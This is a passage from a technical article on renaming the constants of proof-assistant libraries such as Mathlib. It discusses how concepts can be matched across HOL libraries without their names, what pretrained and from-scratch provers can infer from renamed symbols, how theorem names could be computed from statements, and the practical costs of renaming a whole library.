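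Cancellation still leaves the integers, the real numbers and many other possibilities. The definitions can settle the rest, because renaming changes the labels in a definition but not its shape. Suppose the library builds its numbers from a starting element z and a successor function s, and defines f by

- f a z = a
- f a (s b) = s (f a b)

Then f is addition of natural numbers, whatever anyone calls it. Li's scrambled version of the Natural Number Game kept this structure.

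Some ambiguities remain because the mathematics is symmetric. All the lattice laws stay true if one swaps union with intersection, the empty set with the whole set, and "contained in" with "contains", so one can't tell from those laws alone which operation is the union. A library normally also has theorems that connect sets with their elements, and these break the symmetry.

### Finding the same concept in two libraries

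People who want to move theorems between proof assistants need to know which constants correspond, so researchers have tested how well properties identify a concept in real libraries. *Matching concepts across HOL libraries* (Gauthier and Kaliszyk, 2014) describes a program that finds matching constants without looking at their names. It compared HOL Light, its close relative HOL4, and Isabelle/HOL, the main version of Isabelle. Definitions are a poor guide to which constants match, because two libraries can define the same concept differently. For example, Isabelle/HOL defines the integers through pairs of natural numbers, while HOL Light defines them as a subset of the real numbers.

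The program blanks out the constants in each theorem, so that x * y = y * x becomes a pattern that any commutative operation fits. It then scores each pair of constants, one from each library, by the patterns they share, giving rare patterns more weight. HOL Light has 25 constants with a commutativity theorem and HOL4 has 40, so sharing that pattern adds only 1/25 × 1/40, or 0.001, to a pair's score. A pattern that only one constant in each library fits adds 1. The program also reduces the scores of constants that fit many patterns, since they are likely to share some by chance.

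It then accepts the best pair whose types are compatible, gives both constants the same new label and starts again. Each match makes further theorems comparable, and so helps with the next. Gauthier and Kaliszyk checked the top of each list by hand:

| Libraries | Pairs checked | Correct | Correct before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light and HOL4 | 203 | 177 | 112 |
| HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL | 131 | 109 | 65 |
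| HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL | 98 | 78 | 55 |

These success rates cover only the highest-scoring pairs, not the constants further down. Gauthier and Kaliszyk also matched the logical symbols, such as "and", "or" and "for all", by hand, so the program did not have to. Still, it distinguished concepts that share most of their laws. Integers and matrices can both be added and multiplied, but each library has a theorem that every integer is a natural number or minus a natural number, and no such theorem for matrices.

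The 2017 version of the program covers six proof assistants and lets the score of each pair affect the others. It found HOL4 counterparts for a little under 300 of HOL Light's 790 constants. Its mistakes are what the small example above would predict. The theorems x + 0 = x and x × 1 = x have the same pattern, which suggests matching + with × and 0 with 1. When Gauthier and Kaliszyk compared Isabelle with Mizar, Isabelle's divisibility relation scored 0.82 with Mizar's ≤ and only 0.58 with Mizar's divisibility. Divisibility and ≤ both order the natural numbers, so they share many laws. Results with Mizar, which is based on set theory, were much poorer, and almost none of the matches after the fiftieth were correct.

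In a few cases the names misled the people checking the results. The program paired Rocq's `rev_append` with HOL4's `REV`, which looked like an error. After reading the definitions, Gauthier and Kaliszyk found that both constants reverse one list and attach it to the front of another. The same thing happened with `measure` and `gtof`.

A renamed copy of Mathlib would be far easier to match with the original than HOL Light is with HOL4. Those two libraries share 1,457 patterns, out of roughly 9,000 in one and 11,000 in the other, whereas a renamed copy shares all of its patterns with the original. Anyone who had both copies could undo almost all of the renaming. The exceptions are constants that are exact mirror images of each other.

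Recovering the usual names by matching concepts across two libraries requires access to both. *Sharing HOL4 and HOL Light proof knowledge* (2015) points out that before any concepts are matched, theorems in two libraries have no features in common, so premise selection can return only theorems from the library in which the user stated the problem. A prover trained only on a renamed library is always in that position. It can learn everything about how f behaves, but it has no second library in which f is called addition.

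The large-scale organisation of mathematics also survives renaming. Li and colleagues took only the links between Mathlib's declarations (its theorems, definitions and other named items) and used a standard algorithm to divide the declarations into groups with many internal links. Seven large groups contained 99% of the library, and the researchers recognised them as fields such as algebra, category theory and analysis. The groups agreed moderately with Mathlib's own top-level divisions, scoring 0.34 on the scale from 0 to 1. Category theory stood out, with 97% of its declarations in one group.

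The researchers, not the algorithm, supplied the word "algebra" after looking at the names. The groups partly reflect how people work, because 44% of the links come only from proofs, against 8% only from statements, and someone chose how to prove each theorem. Renaming leaves those choices in the training data, and they probably reveal more about human mathematicians than `comm` does.

### What the prover already knows

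Whether the recovered word "addition" helps depends on the prover. There is an argument that renaming can't matter for a prover trained from scratch, provided the network reads each name as a single token. Before training, the developer gives every token a random list of numbers, which training then adjusts. All the lists come from the same distribution, so it makes no difference on average which token receives which list. If the developer replaces `add` with `c3` everywhere, the same training runs are possible, with the same probabilities, so the prover's expected score is exactly the same.

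Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tested a much harsher form of renaming in *Lexinvariant Language Models*. They trained small language models from scratch and represented each symbol by a new random list of numbers in every passage, so the models couldn't learn a fixed meaning for any symbol. Such a model has to treat "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as the same phrase and work out each letter's role from the passage itself.

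With single characters as symbols, the model nearly caught up with an ordinary one. After 511 characters, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character) was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model, a difference of about 0.76 bits per character. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, the gap closed much more slowly because few pieces occur twice in a passage of 512. It closed faster on computer code than on English. A renamed library is an easier case than any of these because `c3` means addition in every file, and the prover can learn that over its whole training.

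The argument fails if the network splits names into pieces, as most language models do. The names `add_comm` and `mul_comm` share the piece `comm`, which links the two theorems before the prover processes either statement. Names like `t604` and `t29` provide no such link. HOL Light has separate constants for adding natural numbers, integers and real numbers, so the shared word `ADD` in `INT_ADD_ASSOC` and `REAL_ADD_ASSOC` leaks a human classification of these operations as related. A prover could learn this classification without knowing any English.

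It is unclear how much this classification helps. The prover could work out most of it from the statements, as Gauthier and Kaliszyk's program does. It matters less in Mathlib, because contributors prove `add_comm` only once, for all suitable types, using a single general constant for +. If that constant is renamed f, it is still the same f for integers and real numbers. Experiments on Rocq provers had mixed results: word pieces helped Passport, while names slightly hurt Graph2Tac.

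A pretrained model, by contrast, already has the human knowledge, and `add` only calls it up. Renaming removes this cue, but the laws f satisfies may supply another. Huang and colleagues also gave their model English text in which each letter stood for another, and trained a small extra network to read the true letters from the model's internal state. By the end of a passage, 99.6% of the extra network's guesses about the cipher were right. It could do this only because its training had included the real alphabet. Similarly, a prover can recognise f as addition only if it has encountered addition under its usual name.

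Letters are easier to decipher than mathematical constants, because English has few letters and they recur constantly. But a developer can't rely on a pretrained model failing to recognise renamed arithmetic, particularly now that models are much stronger. Renaming makes sense for keeping knowledge from a prover that has never had it, but it mostly makes a pretrained model's work harder. *Construction-Verification* notes that a language model's proving score depends partly on its familiarity with Mathlib's naming conventions, and renaming removes that advantage.

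### Names computed from renamed constants

A developer can remove the human choices but keep the index by having a program rename the constants and then build each theorem's name from its new statement, instead of assigning random names. The results would look something like `C0_EQ_C3`, which Aspinall and Kaliszyk's placeholder scheme produces from `DIV_EQ_0`, although their program started from a name written by a person.

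Plain transcription is not quite enough. The table shows it for five laws, with a second method beside it:

| Human name | Statement | Transcription | Pattern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_comm` | f a b = f b a | `f_eq_f` | `p1_f` |
| `mul_comm` | g a b = g b a | `g_eq_g` | `p1_g` |
| `add_assoc` | f (f a b) c = f a (f b c) | `f_f_eq_f_f` | `p2_f` |
| `add_left_comm` | f a (f b c) = f b (f a c) | `f_f_eq_f_f` | `p3_f` |
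| `mul_add` | g a (f b c) = f (g a b) (g a c) | `g_f_eq_f_g_g` | `p4_g_f` |

Transcription leaves out the variables, so it gives associativity and `add_left_comm` the same name. Pattern codes avoid this clash. The program blanks out the constants, as Gauthier and Kaliszyk's does, numbers each resulting pattern, and adds the constants at the end of the name. The names of both commutativity theorems then begin with `p1`, so they still share the link that `comm` provided.

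Giving every pattern its own code would produce a very long list. Gauthier and Kaliszyk found 11,450 different patterns in 16,191 HOL Light theorems, or about 1.4 theorems per pattern. The program could instead give codes only to the most frequent patterns and transcribe the rest, adding a number where two names clash. It would then choose its codes by counting, whereas people chose `comm` and `assoc`.

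Apart from those added numbers, such a name gives no new information to a reader who has the statement and the naming rules. The prover can still use it as an index. To check whether the library has a theorem that g is commutative, it can look up `p1_g`. If Lean returns an error, the library has no such theorem in that form.

A hash also has zero entropy, but it makes a much poorer index. A program computes this fixed-length string from the statement, and even the smallest change to the statement gives an unrelated string. A prover could therefore use hashes to check whether the library contains an exact statement, but not to find similar ones. Aspinall and Kaliszyk mention a proposal by Josef Urban to name theorems by their hashes.

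Computed names are also less stable than most human names. Generalising a theorem changes its statement, which may change its computed name, and then every proof that cites it needs an update. According to *Growing Mathlib*, such generalisations are very common. These name changes don't matter for a fixed copy of the library used only as training data. For a library still in use, a program would have to recompute the names with every new version and merge duplicate theorems, since two copies of a statement would get the same name.

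### What a mass renaming costs

Mathlib and the Lean libraries beneath it contain about 308,000 declarations, with 8.4 million links between them. By Li and colleagues' count, Lean adds 74% of these links automatically, which leaves about 2.2 million visible in the source, too many to change by hand.

Programs can do the mechanical part of renaming. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of online tools for Lean, including one for renaming. Given some code and a list of old and new names, the tool changes the declarations and everything that refers to them, and by default has Lean check the result. The tool's manual page, Axiom Math's *rename*, gives an example in which `original.symm` becomes `renamed.symm`, where `symm` is shorthand for turning the equation around.

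In another of the page's examples, the user renames a type from `enum` to `caseEnum`, and its elements become `caseEnum.caseA` and `caseEnum.caseB`, with the second half of each name unchanged. If a developer renamed a type of natural numbers to `c2` in this way and forgot about its parts, the library would contain `c2.zero` and `c2.succ`, which would reveal what `c2` is. Lean also generates names such as `PartialOrder.toPreorder`, which contain the names of two constants. The list of new names has to cover all of these.

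AXLE is not yet suited to renaming all of Mathlib. Its public service does not generally support projects with many files, and Mathlib has more than 7,500. Xin and colleagues also warn that several of their tools may fail on certain inputs.

Some software depends on names. The `to_additive` tag translates a theorem name word by word, so it cannot translate `t29`. Lean's `ring` command, which proves algebraic identities, recognises addition by the name of its constant. Xin and colleagues found a less obvious case when they compared their proof checker with SafeVerify. Their results differed on seven of 999 proofs, always for the same reason. Lean includes the name of the file's module in the internal names of private theorems, so compiling the same code under two module names gives its private theorems different names. SafeVerify compared these names and reported some theorems as missing,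 although the main theorem was the same in both versions.

Outside projects that use the library would break as well. Mathlib usually handles this with a temporary marker that links the old name to the new one, but here the markers would form a complete dictionary from opaque names to human ones, which would defeat the purpose of renaming. Renaming files is harder still, because any project that imports a file by its old name stops compiling before Lean can show a warning. Mathlib's maintainers therefore leave a file with the old name in place.

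The developer can avoid most of these problems by leaving the library unchanged and putting a translation table between it and the prover. The table has to cover everything Lean sends back, including error messages, since one untranslated message could reveal what `c3` is. With Blaauwbroek's graph format for Rocq, a prover doesn't have to choose a name when it introduces a new assumption in a proof.

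People still have to read the results. Aspinall and Kaliszyk compare Flyspeck's random names to the output of obfuscators, programs that scramble the names in software to make it hard to understand. The developer can translate the prover's work back into human names for a reviewer, but the reviewer must then trust the translation table too. The kernel checks that a proof is valid, but it doesn't check that the reviewer sees the right statement. If the table swapped < and ≤, a reviewer might approve a theorem that the prover never proved.

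The table also has no entry for anything the prover defines. If the prover introduces `c70001` and proves fifty theorems about it, a program like Gauthier and Kaliszyk's might match it to a known concept. If there is no match, somebody has to read the definition and the theorems, work out what the object is, and name it.
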